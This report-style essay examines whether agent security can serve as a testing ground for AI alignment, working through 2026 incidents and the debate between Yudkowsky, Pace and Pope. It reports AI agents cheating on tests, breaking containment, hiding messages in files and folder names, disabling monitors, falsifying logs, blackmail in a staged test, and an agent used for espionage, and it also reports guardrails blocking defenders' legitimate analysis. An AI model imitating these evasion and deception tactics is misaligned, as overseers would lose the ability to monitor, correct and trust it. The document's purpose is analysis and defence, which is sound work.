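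If the reporting deadline ran from discovery, disclosure would not have to wait for a fix. Nolan reports that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. But the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. The European Commission says it received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

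A law that sets a reporting deadline would have to specify whether the time starts when anyone at the company sees the behaviour or when someone understands it. At OpenAI, one team saw the Artifactory message board in May, but the leaders handling the July outage still didn't know about it.

### Was it only an access problem?

Companies that sell security products tend to describe agent failures as failures of access control, as Keeper Security's chief executive did after the PocketOS deletion. *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026), an article on the security trade site eSecurity Planet, similarly presents the wiki incident as exposing gaps in read-only internet controls. Keeper sells access controls and eSecurity Planet publishes guides to buying them, so both have a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

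It is still partly right. OpenAI already had a rule against posting, but the rule failed because OpenAI's software did not enforce it. Blocking the usual ways of sending data may not be enough, since some sites let a page be edited just by loading an ordinary web address. A safer design would give agents saved copies of web pages instead of a live connection. The agents would lose access to the latest information, which many tests can do without, and none of their requests would reach a real site. OpenAI had good reason to build this in advance, because it never wanted the agents to post.

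Better aims would also have prevented this incident, as they would have at Hugging Face. An agent that shared OpenAI's aims would not have swapped answers with other agents, and certainly would not have moved them to a new page to hide them from a moderator. Calling the incident an access problem does not explain why thousands of messages were about cheating.

### Who should investigate?

A company that treats an incident as a research question also decides what to study and what to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to change this. AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, and independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

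Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, perhaps by searching the training data for rewarded examples of similar behaviour, retraining the model without them, and checking whether the behaviour became rarer. They would also judge whether the company's planned fix addressed the cause.

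For this, METR says outsiders need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data with automated classifiers. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a shorter one. METR has an interest in this proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to do the work.

METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this. OpenAI's terms limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, which excluded the wiki activity in May and June. The terms also left out the separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI removed some quantitative details to protect its intellectual property. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands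 of pages of logs. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies for continued access and have to weigh how hard to press them.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can receive model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. This is much of what METR had asked for. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. But OpenAI agreed to these assessments in advance, and the agreements do not give anyone the power to demand records after an incident, so Krueger's objection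 still applies.

Reliable records matter more if agents can tamper with monitoring. METR's June catalogue contained no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to effectively disable a monitor and suppress its alerts.

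Governments can demand records, but the company may resist. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and failed to secure its tests. The state says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned activity and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled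 on the claims.

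## What agent security can teach about AI safety

The table puts the permission question and the aims question to each of the main cases, and notes where people dispute the answer.

| Case | Would a permission rule have stopped it? | Would better aims have avoided it? | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes. Microsoft could have blocked every route to an unapproved address. | Probably not. The model could not reliably tell whose instructions it was reading. | Yes. Some researchers count obeying planted text as an alignment failure. |
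| Meta's support assistant | Yes. Software could have checked who owned the account. | Mostly not. Owners and thieves can type the same request. | No |
| Muse's keyboard sale | Yes. Muse could have had to ask before sending a home address. | Probably not. Sellers usually want buyers to have the pickup address. | No |
| PocketOS's database | Yes. Railway could have delayed the deletion. | Probably. A careful agent would have asked first. | Yes. Some security companies see only an access failure. |
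| The key on GitHub | Partly. OpenAI could have blocked unfamiliar keys, but not reliably. | Yes, if the model also respected strangers' rights. | Yes. Many security experts think basic controls would have been enough. |
| The invented earnings figures | No. A model that can answer a question can make up the answer. | Yes. The model would have admitted that it found nothing. | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes. OpenAI could have given each agent its own read-only packages. | Yes. The agents would have reported that they could not solve the task. | Yes. Some blame the containment and others the agents. |
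| The blackmail test | No. An office agent has to read and send email. | Yes. The model would have accepted its replacement. | Yes. The test left the model few other options. |
| AISI's July test | Yes. AISI could have allowed only the sites that supplied tools. | Yes. AISI did not want to harass strangers. | Partly. The model may have taken some targets for simulations. |
| The German wiki | Yes. OpenAI could have given the agents saved copies of web pages. | Yes. The agents would not have swapped answers. | Yes. Some see only a gap in access controls. |

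EchoLeak, Meta's assistant and the keyboard sale are mainly security failures, while the invented figures and the blackmail are failures of aims. In the other five cases, either better security or better aims would probably have helped. Those five are the best support for treating agent security as a testing ground for AI safety, because security engineers can work on blocking each failure while alignment researchers work on explaining it. The cases were not picked at random, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common each kind of failure is.

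### Who has made the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a strong version of the argument in a 2016 essay. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, a later post, quotes his claim that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and that the reverse is also true. His first reason was that an AI system that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that hold up against adversaries. His second was that if advanced AI could fail badly on its own, an adversary will probably cause that kind of failure deliberately first.

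The cases partly support his prediction about adversaries. In January 2025, the EchoLeak researchers made an assistant send private data to an outside server, and within about a year an OpenAI model had uploaded a file to the internet with no attacker involved. People were also stealing leaked keys long before agents did. But the message board that led to the Hugging Face break-in began with agents looking for missing files, and no published account mentions an attacker who had set up something similar first.

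Other writers claim only that the two fields need similar habits of thought. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares the strain of designing a system smarter than its designers with that of defending a computer against intelligent attackers. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes a more concrete example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He suggests alignment work to people who would lock away a file of passwords and also scramble the passwords, so that a thief who got the file could not read them. Such people prepare for the first defence to fail, as AI control researchers do.

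The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI have been more cautious in recent statements, and neither claims that security and alignment are the same problem. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Forum, which is an association of AI developers, deals mainly with attackers. It adds that the same protections "may also be relevant to preventing accidental harm" when an agent does something its user did not intend. In a statement on the German wiki, printed by Engadget, OpenAI said that even examples unlike traditional security incidents "could provide insight into AI behavior and future risks".

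*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the fields by intent, with safety covering unintentional failures and security covering deliberate attacks. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither category well, because no person intended it but the agents attacked the company deliberately.

### Failures that nobody staged

Nobody set up the PocketOS deletion or the Hugging Face break-in to see what an agent would do. These incidents therefore avoid the objection that researchers pushed the model into misbehaving, which can be made against any test like the blackmail scenario.

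Researchers can also turn an accident into an experiment. After its July test went wrong, AISI built a simulation of it to compare OpenAI's models. Anthropic replayed the original run and found that Mythos 5 attacked far more often than three other models. The accident alone could not have shown how the models differed under similar conditions. This is probably the clearest example so far of a security incident producing evidence about alignment.

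However, less of this evidence comes from ordinary customers' use than the argument implies. Meta's assistant and Muse failed in public use, but mainly because of permissions. The clearest cases of overreach came from companies' internal work and from tests, including the break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's July run. The PocketOS deletion happened to a customer, but there is little public evidence of what the model knew.

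Many failures that occur outside staged tests also have nothing to do with an agent's aims. Li and colleagues note that an agent's recovery system may repeat an action the agent has already taken, or apply a result to data that has since changed. Investigators have to rule out such faults before they can treat an incident as evidence about alignment.

Real incidents might show how often agents misbehave, or include early versions of the most dangerous failures, but so far this is only a hope. METR's catalogue could not provide a rate, and companies have often discovered or disclosed incidents months late.

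### Checking an action against a permission

It is hard to determine a model's goals, but often easy to determine whether it had permission to do what it did. AgentDojo's software can check whether money has left a simulated account, regardless of why the agent sent it. In a real case, investigators could say that OpenAI's agents had no right to use Hugging Face users' credentials, whatever the agents' reasons were.

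This works best when software can read the limit, such as the scope of a token. But a task's limits usually exist only in ordinary language. Checking credentials alone would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, the blackmail email or GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research.

Engineers are trying to put more details of the task into the credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two contributors to NIST's draft on agent identity, describes several standards for this. Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request a narrowly described right instead of a broad category of access. Ana's agent, for example, might get a token that can buy one flight to Lisbon below a set price. Transaction Tokens is meant to pass the details of a request along a chain of agents, so that each agent gets only the rights it needs.

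If these standards succeed, more failures will be clear violations. But someone still has to turn a request like "book my travel" into precise terms, and Booth and colleagues ask the public how an agent might convey what it intends to do. Even a record without violations wouldn't reveal a model's aims, since the model may stay within its limits only because it can't get past them.

### Who pays for the work

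Alignment researchers often have to persuade funders to pay for research into harms that have not happened yet, but companies are already losing money and customers because of agent failures. Railway changed its systems after the failure at PocketOS, as did Meta after the failure on Instagram. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST's draft received more than 600 formal responses, which suggests that many organisations want this problem solved.

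Companies want a solution, but that has not made them careful. NIST warns that early deployments are again putting features and quick returns ahead of security. People share their own passwords with agents because that is the fastest way to get the agents working. NIST says that for consumers, the secure option will also have to be easy.

Companies also have more reason to pay for protection when they or their customers would bear the loss. The owner of the GitHub key and the moderators of DseWiki were not paying OpenAI for protection. Companies will sometimes pay heavily to deal with misalignment, as OpenAI did when it began reviewing its records and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But it did this after a public scandal and questions from Congress.

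Money for security may not pay for research into agents' aims. Once Railway can undo a deletion, it has little commercial reason to find out why an agent made it. Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason to investigate, because the same model may cause trouble for many customers.

A well-funded field can also make slow progress. Adversarial machine learning studies inputs designed to fool models, and in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer security researcher offers the field's history to alignment researchers as a "cautionary tale". Christodorescu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from that history, because attackers kept finding ways around models trained to resist them.

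### Measures that limit harm whatever its cause

The case for shared remedies can be written as a simple formula:

H = n × s × d

The total harm from agents is the number of harmful actions they attempt, times the share that succeed, times the average damage each success does. Better training aims to reduce the number of attempts. Least privilege and isolation reduce the share that succeed, and making actions reversible reduces the damage. If new limits cut the success rate from 10% to 1% and nothing else changes, the harm falls by 90%, whether the attempts come from planted instructions, mistakes or the model's own aims.

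At PocketOS, for example, a delay on deletions would have protected the data whether the agent had made an honest mistake, been careless or ignored a rule.

The value of s can depend on the agent's goal and skill. A sandbox may stop nearly every accidental connection to the internet but fail against agents looking for a way out. At Hugging Face, the agents also shared what they found, so one agent's discovery raised s for hundreds of others. These cases show that limits on access reduce harm from today's agents, but not that the same limits will hold against much more capable ones.

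There is some reason to hope that security methods could work even against highly intelligent AI. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* cites an argument by Christine Peterson and co-authors that formally secure systems stay secure however intelligent the attacker is. A formally secure system, such as the operating system core seL4, has been mathematically proved to meet its security specification. But the proof covers only what the specification describes, and few of the services agents use have such a proof.

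Another advantage of enforcing limits with software outside the model is that they can stay in place when the model changes. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a security assessment applies only to a particular set of trusted parts and rules, so engineers have to repeat it when one of those changes. If a company relies on the model's training for protection, it therefore has to assess every new model. A more capable model might still find a flaw in the outside limit that the old one missed.

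Only some of the benefits of logging carry over to AI agents. Li and colleagues explain that ordinary computer systems give people broad access on the assumption that most mean well, work slowly and fear being caught in an audit. An agent works much faster and has no job or reputation to lose, so logs may not deter it. Logs are still useful as evidence, as when OpenAI's records showed a model searching for leaked keys. But this requires that the agent can't change them. OpenAI's agents had begun learning to falsify their logs, and Booth and colleagues ask how to make such logs tamper-proof.

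Outside reviewers have already revealed facts that companies had missed or kept quiet. Independent researchers found the posts on the German wiki, and METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, but both discoveries came after the event. Whether outside reviewers can prevent an incident depends on how much access they have beforehand, and OpenAI's November agreements with METR and others have not yet produced results.

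### What the Frontier Model Forum and NIST recommend

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic safeguards, which apply a fixed rule every time (such as a block on network traffic), from probabilistic ones, which work only some of the time (such as a classifier that looks for attacks). It recommends combining them because fixed rules alone may make agents less useful, and it warns against relying on detection alone.

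For AI safety, the most important distinction is instead whether a safeguard still works if the model's aims are wrong. The table applies this test to the main measures that the Forum and NIST discuss.

| Measure | Does it depend on the agent's good behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions by their source | Yes, entirely. |
| Reading the agent's reasoning for signs of an attack | Yes. The agent has to write down what it is really doing. |
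| Using a separate classifier to flag attacks | Not directly, but the classifier can make mistakes or miss a kind of attack it was not trained on. |
| Confining the agent to a sandbox with limited network access | No, unless the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox. |
| Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrow tokens | No, but this does not cover keys the agent finds elsewhere. |
| Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions | Partly. Software has to trigger the request, and the person needs an accurate description of the action. |
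| Keeping audit logs | No, if the agent can't alter them. |

The advice on identities and tokens comes mainly from NIST, which also recommends tokens that work only for a program that can prove it is their rightful holder. The program proves this by signing each request with a secret key that it never sends, so a copied token is useless by itself. This would have been a good defence against the model that searched GitHub for leaked keys, but the service that issues those keys has to adopt it.

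Some security advice is designed to stop an attacker and works less well when there isn't one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that in riskier uses, no agent should combine Willison's three ingredients: private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate externally. Ana's agent has all three. An agent with a client's accounts and an internet connection, but no exposure to strangers' text, would satisfy the rule but could still publish the accounts on its own initiative, much as OpenAI's model uploaded its list of lakes.

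Other protections against attackers should also restrain an agent acting on its own. The Forum describes a system that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not publicly indexed, since an attacker can hide stolen data in a new address. The same check should stop an agent from posting on a wiki by opening an address that contains its message, because that address would not be indexed yet.

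NIST warns in a post that even under strict limits, an agent's "opportunistic nature" can lead it to exploit flaws or find abandoned credentials. OpenAI's agents did something very similar at Hugging Face and on GitHub. NIST proposes better management of identities and credentials, but the post does not discuss how to make agents less inclined to look for ways around their limits.

Practical guidance on agent security is also unfinished. In mid-November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the comments it had received and was still asking for more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the original draft said "AI".

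The project starts with agents that organisations run on their own systems. Booth and colleagues exclude systems that only look up passages for a model to answer from, which would probably rule out the version of Copilot that EchoLeak exploited. They also leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. OpenAI's agents were untrusted outside agents to Hugging Face and DseWiki, so the first guidance may help a company restrain its own agents but do little to protect the websites those agents visit.

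## Where the comparison breaks down

Security engineers can usually assume that the attacker is separate from the system they are protecting, that the system's owner can say what is allowed, and that they can repair a flaw after it causes trouble. An AI system with aims of its own might violate all three assumptions.

### The adversary may be the model

To attack Copilot, Aim's researchers had to get their text in from outside, so Microsoft could work on keeping such text out. A misaligned model doesn't need a way in, because it already reads the requests, makes the plans and holds the credentials. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Ben Pace cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that building bridges that stay up is simply part of bridge building. Pace adds that AI is unusual, as if a slightly faulty bridge might look for its own weak points, hide them from the engineers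 and wait until it could collapse all at once.

Security engineers deal with disloyal insiders too, and Shah and colleagues borrow their methods. It may also matter less than it seems whether the adversary is inside or outside. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that what makes an attacker dangerous is the search for flaws, whoever carries it out. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, the chance that a random input does so is:

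10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

Even at a billion random inputs per second, the program would almost certainly not fail before the end of the universe, but someone who understands it might quickly find an input that makes it fail.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face searched in this way without any outside attacker. Ordinary package downloads would probably never have triggered the flaws in Artifactory, but the agents were looking for any way to finish tasks that seemed impossible. A defence that holds against determined outsiders should therefore also help against a model that keeps searching for a way to finish its task.

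AI developers have one advantage over Microsoft, which can't make thieves stop wanting its customers' data. They can try to train a model that doesn't look for ways around its limits. Yudkowsky thinks this should come first. He considers a system badly designed if it would hurt people whenever its search succeeded, even if other defences make the search fail. Access control can't help with this because it only takes effect once the model has chosen what to attempt.

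### Rules need intentions that someone can write down

A permission check compares an action with a rule, such as a price limit that Ana could have written into her agent's token. But she may also want a journey that doesn't exhaust her before the conference, and she may not know how much that matters to her until she sees the options. Pace asks how people should instruct an agent more intelligent than they are when they don't fully know what they want. He notes that optimisation amplifies the difference between what people say they want and what they want, which is a form of Goodhart's law. If Ana asks only for the cheapest flight, a mediocre agent will find her a fairly cheap one, while a very good agent might find one that is even cheaper because it lands after her talk.

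OpenAI had trouble separating cheating from legitimate shortcuts in training. According to its technical report, most of the cheating by its models consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. But the company often wants a capable agent to find shortcuts. A programmer who searches old versions of the code for a colleague's fix to a similar bug is doing the job well, while the same search during a test may be cheating. OpenAI can remove a shortcut from a test once it knows about it, but it can't list every shortcut in advance.

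MIRI's dialogue recommends that the operator approve particular methods, rather than list everything that could go wrong, and that the system wait for approval before it uses a new one. An owner who can't define good behaviour may still be able to list some acceptable actions. Saltzer and Schroeder gave similar advice in 1975. The approach works well when the approved actions are narrow, but badly for an office agent that is allowed to send email, since the blackmail in Anthropic's test was an email.

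A model can also infer rules that nobody wrote down. Some of the agents at Hugging Face worked out that the attack was outside their scope but went ahead anyway.

### Failures that nobody sees

A customer complains when a thief empties their bank account, but when an agent does weaker work than it could, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research, there may be no obvious victim to complain and no forbidden action in the logs.

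Pace compares the problem to a prison whose staff send prisoners to work around the site. The staff start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The work there improves, but prisoners who were planning to dig a tunnel in block 17 now dig it in block 18. Partial visibility has made the prisoners more useful without making the prison more secure. Pace notes that developers can already see every number inside a model, but that this does not mean they understand its reasoning.

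After Artifactory failed on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable paths it knew of and restricted the requests agents could make. Agents had been leaving messages in files. Within two days of the repairs, they were leaving them in folder names instead, and they soon found another flaw that gave them internet access. They do not seem to have been hiding from OpenAI's staff, but as in Pace's prison, the repairs closed particular routes and left the agents just as inclined to look for others.

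Training against visible failures could make this worse. Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies and its developer can detect 80 of them. Further training removes 64 of the 80, leaves eight unchanged and teaches the model to hide the other eight. The developer now detects eight, 90% fewer than before, but the model still has 36, only 64% fewer. Of those 36, 28 are hidden, up from 20 before the training.

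Security engineers also face silent failures, since a spy who copies a file leaves the original in place. AI developers have an advantage over security engineers, because they can often read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says the agents in the Hugging Face attack stated very explicitly in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive the test's scorer. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts but seemed uninterested in altering their recorded reasoning.

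Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is not very reassured by this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but easily could have been if they had wanted to fool people instead of software. Nobody has tested this claim, but it is plausible because the same false records that the agents were learning to produce for the scorer also reached METR.

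### Harms that allow no second attempt

Software companies learn from failure, but they can be slow to do so. *Security Mindset* (2022), by a computer security tester who writes as elspood, describes a client with a flaw called cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's code run in other people's browsers. The tester reported it every year, and every year the client added a filter that blocked only the latest attack. It took the software industry many failures to learn that the real remedy was to encode a website's output so that browsers would not run it as code.

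Alignment researchers may not get as many examples of failure to learn from as programmers did. elspood thinks the first real disaster has a high chance of killing everyone, so researchers have to imagine failures that programmers could learn about by experience. Some small harms are already irreversible, as when Muse gave out Matt Robb's address, but people survive them and can prevent the next one.

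A more hopeful view is that researchers will see many near misses before any catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 support this view, since they involved cheating, stolen credentials and cooperation between agents but did not cause a catastrophe. If capabilities keep growing gradually, as Shah and colleagues assume, researchers may have time to study each new kind of failure in a mild form.

Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Writing in August 2026, she expected that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company. The deployment could then bring in newer models, compromise the company's monitoring and gain influence as the company handed more work to AI. She thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a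 full AI takeover. There is no agreed scale for measuring that distance, and people would have some chance to intervene at each of the later steps she describes. Her narrower forecast about rogue deployments is easier to check, but the six months have not yet passed.

A second attempt also helps only if people learn from the first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Companies may have little incentive to learn. elspood recalls that the retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered.

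Building a delay into the system is one way to depend less on warnings. MIRI's dialogue recounts a conversation in which Yudkowsky proposed measuring how quickly an AI system improved itself overnight. The other person thought a sudden jump was unlikely, and Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. The system should suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, which would work whether the jump took a week or a millisecond. Railway's 48-hour wait before deletion works in much the same way, though any such pause works only if the system can't get around it.

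### Copies that fail together

Engineers often add a second check in case the first one fails. If each of two checks misses 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss only one attack in 10,000. If the failures are related, the chance that both miss an attack is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that each check misses an attack, and ρ is the correlation between the two checks' failures. ρ is zero if the failures are independent and one if they always happen together, in which case the second check is useless. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.5, both checks miss about 0.5% of attacks, or 50 times as many as they would if the failures were independent.

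Ordinary software can have this problem too. In MIRI's dialogue, one character proposes encrypting a password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer. The other asks whether seven hidden keys would be even better. The extra keys would add little, because an attacker who had found the first two could probably read the whole disk.

Unlike ordinary programs that share a bug, copies of a model also tend to interpret a situation in the same way, can be persuaded by the same arguments, and can recruit one another. At Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. METR attributes this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers. Some agents looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to risk their own runs on experiments that would help the group.

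The 90% figure probably exaggerates how alike the agents were. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, and only about 1,200 used the board. The rest may never have found it or may have ignored it. The 533 had already chosen to take part in forbidden communication. At least one agent that knew about the attack refused to join.

Shared dispositions can also be useful, because correcting one model corrects every copy later made from it. Different models behaved differently in Anthropic's replays of AISI's July test, so a company might use one developer's model to monitor another's. However, models from several developers behaved harmfully in the blackmail test. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls for each security goal, each independent of the others. To make a check independent of the model, a company would probably need ordinary software or a person to do at least part of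 it.

### A secure agent can work for spies

The measures that protect Ana from a stranger's instructions rely on Ana's own instructions being acceptable. In one case, the principal was the attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group, which the company believes the Chinese state sponsored, used the coding agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

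The operators built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing stolen credentials and sorting through data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it.

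The spies had accounts, connected their own tools and gave the instructions themselves, so they did not need to hijack anyone's agent. CaMeL would not have stopped them, because it treats the user's request as genuine. It might even have helped them, by protecting their agents from any instructions a victim had planted on its own servers.

The aims question is also awkward here, because the answer depends on whose aims the model shares. A model that wanted exactly what the spies wanted would have been more useful to them. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. In *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test*, Tangermann quotes Jacob Klein of Anthropic as saying that this was why people had to review its work. A more honest agent would have served the attackers better. A model that shared Anthropic's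 aims would have refused to attack real victims, but only if it had seen through the lie that this was a test.

Computer security more broadly does have methods for this. Banks look for customers who misuse their accounts, and Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations, and it later improved its detection of cyberattacks. But some of the attacks had already succeeded, and a developer can't ban people who run a model on their own computers.

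A rule against helping with any hacking would also harm defenders. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the campaign, but in 2026 Hugging Face's staff found that the guardrails of leading models blocked their analysis of an attack in progress. Developers could instead check who a customer is before allowing such work, as OpenAI now does for wider access to GPT-6.2 Astra. That would have made the spies' cover story harder to maintain, though they might have found a real security company willing to let them use its name, or stolen an account from one.

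### What access control leaves out

Some problems in AI safety have no real counterpart in access control, such as how to judge work that people can't check. A permission rule can determine whether an agent may submit a study, but not whether the study is right. This matters little when the result is easy to check, such as whether a password opens a file. But checking a long piece of research may take as much skill as doing it, and a company might be using the agent because nobody on its staff has that skill.

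Pace asks whether people can find a principled reason to trust that a more intelligent agent shares their values when they can't predict what it will do. He compares people in this position to a child whose parents do the opposite of what the child wants. The child may not be able to tell whether the parents are acting in its interest. A security team with a similar problem would bring in an outside expert, but that works only while some experts understand the work better than the agent does.

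Another problem is predicting how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) discusses, as an example, whether an AI that people train to act nicely wherever they can oversee it will also do so where they can't. Access control can keep an agent out of some unsupervised situations, but people can't use it to predict what the agent would do in them.

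Access control also depends on somebody having already decided whose aims count. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations. Access controls can give patients, surgeons and the insurer different rights to see and change the schedule, but they can't determine whose wishes should prevail when a patient wants an earlier date, the surgeon wants a rest and the insurer wants a cheaper hospital. People usually settle such conflicts through law, politics and professional ethics. An agent that handles thousands of patients a day will need some way to resolve them. The aims question used throughout this report's cases doesn't provide one, because it presupposes an owner whose aims set the standard.

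### The debate over security thinking

Researchers disagree about whether these differences make security a poor guide to alignment. In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky defends security thinking but distinguishes it from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Someone with a security mindset tries to remove the assumptions a defence depends on.

The dialogue borrows an example from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, presumably thinking replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever engineer might have foreseen this, but a more careful one would have avoided sending mail to an unknown place even if nobody could think of a way to abuse it.

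In May 2026, an agent left the first stray file in Artifactory. It looked like a harmless failure of this kind until other agents began using such files as a message board. An engineer with Yudkowsky's habits would have asked why agents could leave files in a package store at all.

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the dialogue, Yudkowsky's fictional security expert worries most about systems so new that their builders have to invent their own best practices. Even for web applications, a familiar kind of system, elspood spent years finding scalable ways to rule out only about 80% of vulnerabilities, often by denying programmers access to dangerous functions. elspood guesses that aligning AI is several orders of magnitude harder, but offers no measurement to support this.

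Pace was partly responding to Rohin Shah, who was later first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan. Shah thought that people who understand AI systems better are more likely to build systems that do what they want. Pace accepts that understanding usually helps, but he thinks a system that faces a much more powerful adversary also has to be secure, which takes extra work. A commenter on his post suggests avoiding such adversaries. The commenter thinks developers need failures to be extremely rare, but don't face an intelligence that is trying to cause failures until something has already gone wrong. This argument depends on AI improving gradually, and the commenter would be much less optimistic if progress came in sudden jumps.

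Quintin Pope develops the same idea into the most detailed objection to security thinking. Pope first argues that machine learning behaves too strangely for intuitions from other fields to be reliable. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, or add and subtract learned skills by adding and subtracting weights. Swapping two steps in an encryption scheme, by contrast, would probably produce nonsense or a serious security flaw.

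Pope's second argument is that security defences face adversaries who adapt to them, while training methods do not. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, whereas a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time will keep doing so. Pope accepts that users may attack a model after its release, and that a misaligned model would itself be an adversary. But he wants researchers to concentrate on training methods that don't produce misaligned models. He also thinks a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

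The 99% could refer to two different things. If a method gives good values to 99 out of 100 models, and each good model behaves well every time, a developer has only a 1% chance of releasing a bad one. If instead every model behaves well in 99% of its sessions, a model with a million sessions a day will misbehave in 10,000 of them. Pope's argument concerns the first kind of success, while most of the tests and incidents from 2026 concern the second.

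A commenter on Pope's post suggests that anyone who doubts the value of security thinking for parents should look into childproofing, but concedes that this example is not really about values. Much of Pope's point therefore remains unanswered. The commenter also argues that researchers should ask what happens if the AI thinks about each alignment proposal. Yudkowsky replied briefly, calling the post "kinda long" and asking for its strongest point. He then said that critics should address his written arguments instead of the podcast interview Pope had responded to.

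### How the 2026 incidents bear on the debate

Pope supported his case in 2023 by observing that ChatGPT "isn't trying to jailbreak itself". That is no longer true of every model. In 2026, OpenAI reported that an unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had written itself notes to disregard its normal constraints, though it may only have been imitating familiar text. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence, because the agents spent days looking for ways around their limits with no hostile user directing them. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

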